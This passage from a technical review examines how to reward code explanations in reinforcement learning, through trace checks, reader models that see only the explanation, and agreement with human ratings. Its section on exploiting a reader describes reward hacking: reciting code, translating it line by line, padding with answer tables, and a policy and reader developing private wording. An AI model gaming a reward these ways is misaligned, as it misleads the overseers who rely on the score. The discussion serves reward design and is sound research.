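| Average | 76.3 | 80.8 |

The model improved mostly at what the training questions covered. More than nine tenths of the gain comes from the two tests that resemble those questions, on variables and on the next line. On the other five tests, the average gain is half a point, and predicting inputs got worse. When the researchers scored only the next-line questions, accuracy on variables was 68.8 percent, and when they scored only the variable questions, accuracy on the next line was 54.6 percent. A question set for explanations would probably also improve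 mostly what it covers, so a set with no questions about exceptions would do little to improve what the model writes about them.

The balance between the two parts of the reward hardly mattered, as values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.75 gave averages within 0.2 points of each other. Training on trace questions also helped somewhat with tasks other than execution prediction. After further training on unit tests, the model first trained on trace questions averaged 57.1 percent on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 54.9 percent for the one that wasn't.

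### Checkpoints and two levels of credit

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses printed values as checkpoints. A language model adds print statements to each program after important assignments, after loops and before the return. The policy predicts what each one prints before giving its final answer. To keep traces short, the method allows no print statements inside loops. In `capped_mean`, a checkpoint after the loop would show a `total` of 10 and a `count` of 2 for Run A, but not which values the loop skipped or where it stopped.

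The method assigns credit to each prediction at two levels. The first compares attempts at the same checkpoint, using GRPO's usual formula. The second gives a bonus to a correct prediction if later ones are also correct. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the prediction at checkpoint $i$ of $n$ is right and 0 otherwise. The bonus is

$$B_i = r_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} r_j\right)$$

where the second term in brackets counts as 0 at the last checkpoint. The policy's advantage at that checkpoint is the group comparison plus $0.3B_i$. Suppose two attempts both get the first of three checkpoints right. If one also gets both later checkpoints right and the other gets only one, their bonuses are 2 and 1.5, which add 0.6 and 0.45 to their advantages. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the rest of the group, a checkpoint that every attempt gets right still provides a training signal. One that every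 attempt gets wrong provides none.

The bonus shows whether later predictions were right, but not whether the earlier one helped. In the paper's example, a program changes five strings separately and then joins them, so getting the first string right doesn't help with the second. Most claims in a code explanation are also independent, so the bonus would add little. The first level is also hard to transfer to explanations, because it requires every attempt to contain the same steps in the same order. Two explanations of `capped_mean` may cover different behaviours or put them in a different order.

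The paper gives good evidence that a model can reach a correct final answer through mistaken steps. CodeReasoner, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model trained on final answers, predicted 85.6 percent of outputs correctly on CRUXEval but only 63.5 percent of the checkpoints. StepCodeReasoner predicted 91.6 percent of outputs and 80.7 percent of checkpoints correctly. In a worked example, an attempt gets three of six checkpoints wrong but gives the right final answer. A reward for the final answer alone would give it full marks, while the stepwise reward gives it 1.48 out of 2.

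Wang and colleagues report an output accuracy of 88.0 percent in one table and 84.5 percent in another for what appears to be the same model trained without step rewards. The gain from step rewards over final-answer training could therefore be about four points or about seven.

Much of the improvement also depends on having the print statements at test time. StepCodeReasoner averaged 91.1 percent on CRUXEval and 86.5 percent on LiveCodeBench with them, but only 84.8 and 77.0 percent without them. The lower scores are slightly below the 86.0 and 77.7 percent of CodeReasoner, which was trained on final answers. The benefit may therefore come mainly from working through the checkpoints one by one, although the researchers conclude from the scores without print statements that the model has learned to reason about execution in general.

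### Verdicts as a filter for training data

Thakur and colleagues used trace checks to choose training examples. A language model was given the trace of each run and wrote an account of the run, which a program then compared with the trace. One rejected account described a binary search for 5 in the list 1, 3, 5, 7. It described the first step correctly but then missed the match and gave the return value as −1 instead of the recorded 2. The researchers started with 85,000 program-test pairs and kept 54,000 accounts after checking them and removing duplicates.

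The models then learned by imitating the accepted accounts. Their own writing isn't scored during this training, so they can't learn to raise their scores by padding their accounts or leaving claims out, but their mistakes aren't corrected either. The filter is also biased toward vague accounts, because a detailed account gives the checker more chances to find an error.

The largest gain on LiveCodeBench-Exec was 26.6 points, which took the 8-billion-parameter Granite model from 18.3 to 44.9 percent. It came from training on a subset of 25,000 examples that the model couldn't solve beforehand. Training on all 54,000 examples gave a gain of 15.8 points. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to better verification, but both sets had passed the same check and differed in the choice of problems. On a Qwen model, the two sets gave almost equal results, 67.0 and 66.5 percent.

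A separate comparison is better evidence for using traces. The same Qwen model reached 68.2 percent when it learned from trace-based accounts, and 59.3 percent when it learned from accounts that another model wrote without traces and a judge picked as the best. Part of this difference comes from more careful selection of the programs, because the score with trace-based accounts was only 62.1 percent when each problem had one candidate solution and one test. No version used trace-based accounts without checking them afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check contributed.

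### What execution tests leave out

None of these three projects measured whether an explanation of a whole function was true, complete or readable. Their test questions are each about a value, a line, an input or an output in one run. A model could answer every such question about Runs A and B correctly and still write SHORT when asked to explain `capped_mean`.

The accounts that Thakur and colleagues checked are closer to explanations, but each describes one run. "The function skips −2" may be accurate for Run A, but a reader can't learn from it that the function skips every negative number. The researchers also tested whether internally consistent accounts led to correct answers more often. The relation was weak even after training, scoring 0.567 on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

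Training on execution may still help a model explain code, since a model that follows a program correctly should be less likely to describe it wrongly. But StepCodeReasoner's lead disappeared when the same task was given without print statements, so a direct test is needed to show whether the skill carries over to free-form writing.

### Asking a reader who sees only the explanation

With a small change, fixed questions test the explanation itself. The policy writes the explanation, and a reader (a second model or a person) uses it to answer the questions about the program without seeing the code. The scorer then compares the answers with the recorded runs.

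*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) uses this arrangement for specifications. A model answers each question from the specification, without seeing the code or the reference answer. It must cite the passage that supports its answer or mark the answer as uncertain. The final verdict is that the specification agrees with the code, contradicts it or has a gap. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) also has a model answer questions from documentation, in this case for entire code repositories. Its reference answers come from pull requests, which are developers' proposed changes to the code. Pull requests can include the reason for a change, so they could provide questions about purpose that a trace can't answer.

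For `capped_mean`, the reader would get an explanation and calls such as `capped_mean([-1, -3], 5)` (Run B). The next table shows the answers a careful reader should give.

| Question | Recorded answer | SHORT | FULL | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does Run A return? | 5.0 | can't tell | 5.0 | can't tell |
| What does Run B return? | `None` | can't tell | 0 | can't tell |
| Does the −2 in Run A affect the result? | no | no | no | no |
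| Does the 8 in Run A affect the result? | no | can't tell | no | can't tell |

FULL gets three questions right and one wrong, while SHORT and PADDED each get one right and leave three gaps. If a wrong answer loses $w$ points and a gap loses none, FULL scores $(3-w)/4$ and the others score 1/4. FULL therefore wins when $w$ is below 2, as it does under the checklist count. FULL loses the same number of points for its error however a splitter would have divided the claim. An omission that misleads lowers the score more than a plain gap, because a reader who wrongly expects a number from Run B gives a wrong answer.

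The questions have to be ones a good explanation would answer, though. Asking what `total` holds after its second update would reward a policy for narrating internal variables, so the behaviour checklist should guide the choice of questions.

### Rebuilding the code from its description

A reader can also try to rebuild the program from the explanation. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024), a model described a piece of code, which was then removed from its file, and the same model tried to rebuild it from the description and the surrounding code. The score was the share of rebuilt pieces that passed all the unit tests.

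Some code is easy to guess from its surroundings, so they also measured how often the model succeeded with only the instruction "TODO: Implement." On a set of short Python functions, DeepSeekCoder, with 33 billion parameters, succeeded 40.2 percent of the time with its own descriptions, 30.4 percentage points more than with the bare instruction. PaLM 2-S had the worst result on this comparison, as its descriptions lowered its success rate by 0.2 points. These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful.

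Subtracting the reader's score without an explanation matters for evaluation but makes no difference in GRPO, because this baseline is the same for every explanation of a program and GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. The baseline can still help to choose questions, since a question that the reader always gets right without an explanation adds little. A few of these easy questions should stay in the set, because a false explanation can lead the reader to get them wrong.

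Across models, round-trip scores had a 0.96 correlation with scores on ordinary code-writing tests. This supports using round trips to measure coding ability, but not the quality of a description, because a failed rebuild may be the fault of either the description or the model that wrote the code. A rebuild must also pass every test to count, which hides differences between explanations that separate questions preserve. A function rebuilt from FULL would fail because it would return 0 for Run B, and one rebuilt from a much worse explanation would fail too.

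### How a policy could exploit a reader

Allamanis and colleagues used round trips only for evaluation, and they warn that training on the score could teach a model to recite the code instead of describing it. The reader would then copy the code back and get a perfect score. Their limit of 128 characters per description makes reciting harder. A description that short would have room for the four checklist behaviours of `capped_mean`, but not for everything that matters in a file parser, so the limit should grow with the checklist.

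If copied code were blocked, the policy could still translate the program line by line into English. A reader could work out every answer from "add the value to the total, then add one to the count", but a person would learn little more from it than from the source. A length limit discourages such translation too. The inputs in the questions should also stay hidden from the policy and change between training steps, so that it can't fill the explanation with a table of expected results.

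The reader's mistakes add noise. The reader may interpret FULL correctly but miscalculate the mean, so inputs should be short and the arithmetic easy. Before training, the scorer's builders can test the reader on explanations that people have checked and drop any question it still gets wrong. The reader shouldn't be trained alongside the policy, or the two could develop wording that only they can decode. Even with a fixed reader, the policy may adapt to that particular reader, so a different one should do the final evaluation.

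Questions also miss false claims on subjects they don't cover. FULL's guess about sensor readings doesn't affect any of the four answers, so it isn't penalised. A practical reward would use the reader's answers to measure coverage and claim-by-claim trace checks to penalise false statements the questions don't cover, without penalising the same error twice. The guess about sensors would still need the separate penalty for unsupported claims about purpose.

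When a model is the reader, the score is also a poor measure of how much effort an explanation takes to read. The model can find the one useful sentence in PADDED as easily as in SHORT, so both get the same score, although a person has to read ten statements rather than one.

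## Agreement with human judgement

People can judge whether an explanation is true to the code or whether it is complete, clear and useful, and these judgements often differ. Someone checking the explanations of `capped_mean` for truth would rate SHORT and PADDED equally, since neither contains an error, and put FULL last. Someone trying to learn what the function does would probably prefer FULL and find PADDED tedious. No scorer can agree with both people, so a claim that a score "agrees with humans" is hard to interpret unless we know what question the researchers asked them.

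SentenceBERT compares the meaning of a comment with that of a reference. Earlier research found that its scores correlate with people's subjective ratings of correctness, but Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between the same kind of score and whether a comment was accurate. They also object to rating accuracy on a scale, because an average of 3.41 has no clear meaning, while "a fifth of the comments contain an error" does. But a yes-or-no label treats a wrong variable name like a wrong return value. Assigning the label also takes some care, since the first author's labels matched the ones agreed after discussion in only 87 percent of the cases that two authors examined.

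### Four kinds of error

ReFEree, the scoring method from Bae and colleagues, is the most direct test of sentence-by-sentence scoring for code. To find out what goes wrong in code summaries, they had GPT-4o-mini, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder each describe 100 Python and Java functions. Three people marked the errors and found 384, counting only those that at least two of them had identified in the same sentence.

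| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 35% | Misdescribes what a called function does |
| Irrelevant or ungrounded context | 33% | Adds a remark about what the UTC time standard is |
| Type | 15% | Says a function returns a string when it returns a module |
| Name | 14% | Calls `should_remove` by the name `should_exclude` |
| Other, mostly repetition | 3% | Repeats a point already made |

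Traces can expose many functionality and type errors, and names can be checked against the source code. The "irrelevant" category is harder to check because it includes both unsupported guesses, like FULL's about sensor readings, and true but unnecessary remarks, like the one about UTC. This category made up 39 percent of the errors from GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the three models, so it may matter more as other errors become rarer.

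ReFEree asks a language model four yes-or-no questions about each sentence, one for each named kind of error. The model sees the code and the definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the code uses directly. For a summary with $n$ sentences, the score is

$$\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{4} f(S_i, C_j)$$

where $f(S_i, C_j)$ is 1 if sentence $S_i$ has no error of kind $C_j$ and 0 if it has one. If each claim in FULL is a sentence, the false return value fails the questions about functionality and type, and the guess about sensors fails the one about context. FULL then scores 21/24, or 0.88, while SHORT and PADDED score 1.

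### How well the scores matched the labels

To test the method, Bae and colleagues collected 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions from open-source projects. ChatGPT wrote one summary of each, with instructions to include at least one error. Annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 5, where 5 means the code supports everything in the summary and 2 means at least one error would harm a reader's understanding.

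The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and these labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. G-Eval scores the whole summary by following written evaluation steps. All the methods below except BLEU used GPT-4.1-mini.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| FActScore, adapted to code | 0.410 | 0.391 |
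| Simple judge of the whole summary | 0.419 | 0.385 |
| G-Eval | 0.427 | 0.457 |
| ReFEree, code only | 0.432 | 0.469 |
| ReFEree, with definitions | 0.497 | 0.515 |

Splitting the summary into claims did not by itself clearly improve agreement. FActScore agreed with human judgement slightly less than the simple judge on Python and slightly more on Java, and G-Eval agreed more closely than FActScore on both. These results are a reason not to expect splitting alone to improve agreement, but they aren't evidence against trace checks, because FActScore's verdicts here came from a model that read the code without running it.

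Bae and colleagues report that ReFEree improves on G-Eval by 15 percent on Python and 18 percent on Java, averaged over the Pearson correlation and two measures of how well the rankings agree. Only ReFEree had the definitions in that comparison. Bae and colleagues also ran G-Eval with the definitions, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Method | Python, code only | Python, with definitions | Java, code only | Java, with definitions |
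|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.406 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree | 0.404 | 0.459 | 0.438 | 0.480 |

With equal information, ReFEree's lead shrinks to 10 percent on Python and 4 percent on Java. On Python, neither the four questions nor the definitions helped much alone, but together they did. On Java, the definitions account for most of the gain. This suggests that a trace-based scorer should record what happens inside called functions as well as in the function itself. Recording deeper calls may not help, since adding the definitions that those definitions rely on lowered ReFEree's average on Python from 0.459 to 0.448.

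The four questions worked better together than singly. On Python, they averaged 0.459 together with equal weights, compared with 0.419 for the functionality question alone and 0.394 for the question about names. On Java, every question used alone did worse than G-Eval, although the paper's percentages show two of them as improvements. Giving the questions different weights raised the Python average only to 0.462, even though the researchers derived the weights from the same human labels. This is little evidence on weighting errors by harm, because a wrong return value and a trivial slip can both be functionality errors.

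### What these labels measure

Every summary in the benchmark was supposed to contain a planted error. The planted errors imitate those in the 300 natural summaries, but they are more frequent and may be easier or harder to spot. Bae and colleagues chose this design because natural summaries contained too few errors of some kinds.

The labels also began as suggestions from ChatGPT, the model that wrote the summaries. It proposed each label by a vote among three roles, such as code reviewer and original author, and three people then kept or changed the result. People tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable, so the labels could reflect the model's judgement more than theirs. To check this, the researchers compared these labels with ones that people had produced without suggestions. The two sets matched in 89.5 percent of cases and never differed by more than one point, which is good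 evidence that the suggestions did little to bias the labels.

Bae and colleagues deliberately chose not to count omissions. SHORT and PADDED would each get a 5, while FULL would get at most a 2 because it states a false return value. A reward that ranked FULL first would therefore disagree with these labels, but that ranking would be right if the aim was to inform readers. The benchmark can validate a reward's penalty for false claims, but not its credit for coverage.

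ReFEree's answers about single sentences matched the human labels about 93 percent of the time, which is surprisingly high given a correlation of only about 0.5 for whole summaries. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. Python summaries averaged 5.7 sentences, so at four answers per sentence, one or two of the roughly 23 answers per summary would be wrong. Averaging the answers probably also lowers the correlation. If a six-sentence summary has one harmful error that fails a single question, it scores 23/24, or 0.96, but human raters could give it at most a 2. More accurate answers wouldn't fix this. However, the researchers chose the human scale, so the mismatch doesn't prove that readers would naturally judge errors so severely.

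Agreement was much lower on 183 descriptions that developers had written for Python functions. People rated these 4.94 out of 5 on average, which left few differences to detect. ReFEree's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.304, and G-Eval's was 0.006. G-Eval's average rating for the same descriptions was also much lower, at 3.04.

### Easy comparisons raise agreement

Other studies report far higher agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), 15 students with at least five years of development experience rated 300 short summaries of Java code from 0 to 4 on coherence, consistency with the code, fluency and relevance. The ratings from a GPT-4 judge prompted to act as a code reviewer had an average rank correlation of 0.816 with the students' ratings. When Bae and colleagues adapted this judge to their own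 benchmark, the rank correlation was about 0.40 in both languages.

The judge's model and prompt changed between the two studies, but the drop was probably due mainly to the different summaries. Wu and colleagues took their summaries from five older systems, some of which produced near-gibberish. One summary of a method that records a removed session token began "unmarks notification session". Even a crude measure can separate such text from a sensible sentence, and versions of BLEU reached rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.64 on these summaries. On the Bae benchmark, where ChatGPT wrote all the summaries fluently, BLEU's correlations were 0.02 for Python and 0.07 for Java.

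*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, reports the same inconsistency. It lists one study in which BLEU and similar measures agreed with human ratings and another in which they often ranked models wrongly. A scorer's correlation with human ratings depends as much on the texts as on the scorer. The explanations in a GRPO group all come from one policy and tend to resemble each other, so the results on uniformly fluent summaries are the better guide to how a scorer will perform on them.

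Wu and colleagues also describe a mistake that checking a trace could have caught. The judge gave full marks for consistency to a summary that said a method printed its argument followed by a newline. The method called `po` and `pln`, but the judge wasn't given their definitions. The names make the summary's claim plausible, but only the definitions or a recording of the calls could confirm it. In another case, the judge gave 2 out of 4 to a concise summary that the human raters considered effective, perhaps because the judge favours more detailed summaries.

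### Checking one entity at a time

In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) checked how summaries describe each code entity, such as a variable, class or function. Eight annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science reviewed 411 Java summaries from seven models. None of the errors were planted. Each summary took at least 30 minutes to check on average. Two sets of annotators agreed well on the part they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

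Annotators marked 3 percent of the 9,933 entity descriptions as incorrect, but 32 percent of the summaries contained at least one incorrect description. They also rated whole summaries as good, fair or poor, without regard to completeness or conciseness. Summaries rated fair or poor had an average of 1.33 wrongly described entities. A few errors can therefore be enough to lower someone's opinion of a long text, even though they barely change the share of its statements that are correct.

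GPT-4o's macro-F1 for identifying summaries with errors was 0.73 when it checked each entity separately and 0.28 when it judged the summary directly. The direct score is barely above the 0.24 that calling every summary wrong would give, and the smallest model's direct judgements scored exactly 0.24. Maharaj and colleagues explain that direct judging produced many false alarms, including complaints about entities that the summary never mentioned. The experiment therefore shows only that their method beats a badly functioning judge. It doesn't overturn the result from ReFEree's benchmark, where the whole-summary judges worked moderately well.

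### What raters notice and what they miss

Readers' ratings measure impressions, even when the question is about accuracy. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023) asked 954 students in a first programming course to rate explanations of three C functions. Half of the 54 explanations came from other students and half from GPT-3, and each student rated four. GPT-3's explanations averaged 4.12 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.75 for the student-written ones. The averages for accuracy were 4.00 for GPT-3 and 3.78 for students.

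One of the functions averages the negative numbers in an array, and divides zero by zero if there are none. A beginner could easily rate an explanation as accurate without noticing that it omits this case. Expert checks of models from that period were less favourable. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites an early evaluation in which explanations by Codex, a code model from OpenAI, were correct 67.2 percent of the time.

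Experienced readers miss errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers pairs of answers to programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could run the code and search the web, but failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of the comparisons, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They attributed their mistakes partly to ChatGPT's comprehensive, well-organised explanations. The study is small and used GPT-3.5, so its rates don't describe current models, but it shows that readers can prefer a wrong answer even when they have the means to find the error.

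Confident wording makes factual errors harder for people to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write product descriptions, news summaries and instructions, with some prompts asking for an assertive tone and others for a cautious one. Crowdworkers rated the results, and the researchers checked a sample for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68.

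Overall preference is a poor measure of truth. In a separate test of 900 texts, one group marked specific errors and another rated overall quality, and factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did. The effect on code explanations is untested, but "returns 0 when it has counted nothing" could well seem more trustworthy than "appears to return `None`", even if the function does return `None`.

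Agreement with human judgement is a useful test of whether an explanation helps, if researchers measure what readers do with the explanation as well as what they ask for. In *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (2022), students requested line-by-line explanations most often but rated them less helpful for learning than other kinds, and seemed to prefer summaries. The page design may have influenced the requests, but the ratings suggest that a reward shouldn't treat narrating every line as good coverage.

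### Ranking explanations of the same program

GRPO compares explanations of the same program, so a score used as its reward needs to rank those explanations correctly. A high correlation with human ratings over many programs doesn't show that it does.

| Program | Human ratings | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

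The scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings over all nine explanations, because explanations of hard programs are worse and the scorer gives them lower scores. But within each program, the scorer ranks the three explanations in the reverse of the human order, so training on this score would make the worst explanations more likely.

Machine translation research has dealt with this problem for years. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a correlation over all translations from one calculated for each source text and then averaged. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) calculates the share of translation pairs for each source text that the metric orders as people did, then averages over source texts. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes a deliberately inadequate metric that is given only the source text. It scores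 every translation of a text the same, so it can't rank them, but it could still correlate with human ratings across all translations by scoring difficult texts lower.

Averaging over whole systems can hide even more disagreement with human judgement. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlations with human ratings were above 0.9 when researchers compared systems that translate into English, but below 0.5 for single segments. A score might therefore identify the better of two explanation models and still be too noisy to choose between two individual explanations.

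ReFEree's benchmark contains only one summary per function, so it can't test whether the method correctly ranks different summaries of the same program. Some of its 0.497 correlation with human judgement may come from differences between functions. The method's error rate also rises with the number of dependencies, from 3.4 percent for functions with none to 6.8 percent for those with more than ten, so its accuracy within a group of explanations for one program would depend on the program. The correlation is encouraging, but the score needs to be tested on multiple summaries of the same program before anyone uses it for training.

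### Measuring agreement again after training

Training changes the explanations, so agreement measured beforehand may no longer hold. One reason is that errors become rarer, which leaves fewer differences to detect. This can lower the correlation with human judgement, as it did for ReFEree on nearly faultless descriptions, although developers rather than a trained model wrote those.

Training can also lower the scorer's agreement with people by making the explanations it overrates more common. Suppose a scorer agrees with people on only 20 percent of mixed pairs, in which one explanation is padded and the other isn't, and on 90 percent of other pairs. If 2 percent of explanations are padded, about 4 percent of random pairs are mixed, and overall agreement is 87 percent. If training raises the padded share to 50 percent, half of all pairs are mixed, and agreement falls to 55 percent, which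 is close to chance, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

Human ratings can also drift. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways. Confidence doesn't directly increase a reward based on traces, but a policy might still become more assertive if a preference model supplies part of the reward. Raters would then miss more of its errors, and their ratings would overstate the improvement.

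### A study of truth and usefulness

No one appears to have compared trace-based claim scores with human ratings of several explanations of the same program. A suitable study could use 300 functions held out from training, including many that return special values, raise exceptions or change the caller's data. The policy would write a group of eight explanations for each function, as in GRPO, and the researchers would draw one pair at random from each group. Human raters would see the pairs in random order, without the scores or the source of either text.

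Different people should judge truth and usefulness, so that a good impression of the writing doesn't affect the search for errors. The people judging truth need the code, the recorded runs and a way to try new inputs. They should list the errors in each explanation before deciding which has the more serious ones, and they should be able to rate the two as equally accurate. The people judging usefulness should belong to the intended audience. They would get a task, such as calling the function correctly, and then say which explanation helped more, which was more complete and which was clearer.

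Hosking and colleagues used two precautions that would transfer well. They had several people judge some of the same pairs, which showed how much the raters agreed. They also included texts written for a different prompt, to check that raters were paying attention. The raters correctly gave these texts lower ratings over 97 percent of the time. However, they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not affect whether the statements were true. This is further reason to have truth raters document each error instead of giving a general rating.

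The main result would be the share of pairs that the reward ranks the same way people do, reported separately for truth and usefulness. With 300 pairs and 70 percent agreement, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The researchers should compare this result with how often people agree with each other and with how well simple rules do, such as preferring the longer explanation or the one with more claims. If people find the longer explanation more useful in 68 percent of pairs, a reward that matches their choices in 70 percent may be measuring little more than length.

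The two results would also show which part of the reward needs improvement. A score based only on refuted claims should agree well with human judgements of truth and poorly with judgements of usefulness, while checklist recall should do the opposite. The same pairs could supply the preferences needed to set the penalty for a false claim. A further group of raters should give these preferences with the confirmed errors marked, so that they don't miss errors in fluent writing.

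Checking whether the 600 explanations are true would take one rater 300 hours at 30 minutes each, as in Maharaj and colleagues' work. Short functions should take less time, and the researchers could also start with 100 functions and accept a margin of about nine points.

After training, the researchers should repeat the study on new functions. Some pairs should contain two explanations from the trained policy, to test whether the reward still ranks its writing correctly. Others should contain one from before training and one from after, to test whether the policy has improved. A few explanations should also appear with the same facts in two wordings, one more confident and one more cautious, to measure how much tone affects the raters.

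If the trained policy's explanations are more accurate but less useful, the reward probably penalizes omissions too little. If they are more useful but contain more errors, the penalty for false claims is too small or the checker misses too many of them. If the reward keeps rising while neither accuracy nor usefulness improves in human ratings, the policy is exploiting the scorer, and training should stop until the researchers find out how.
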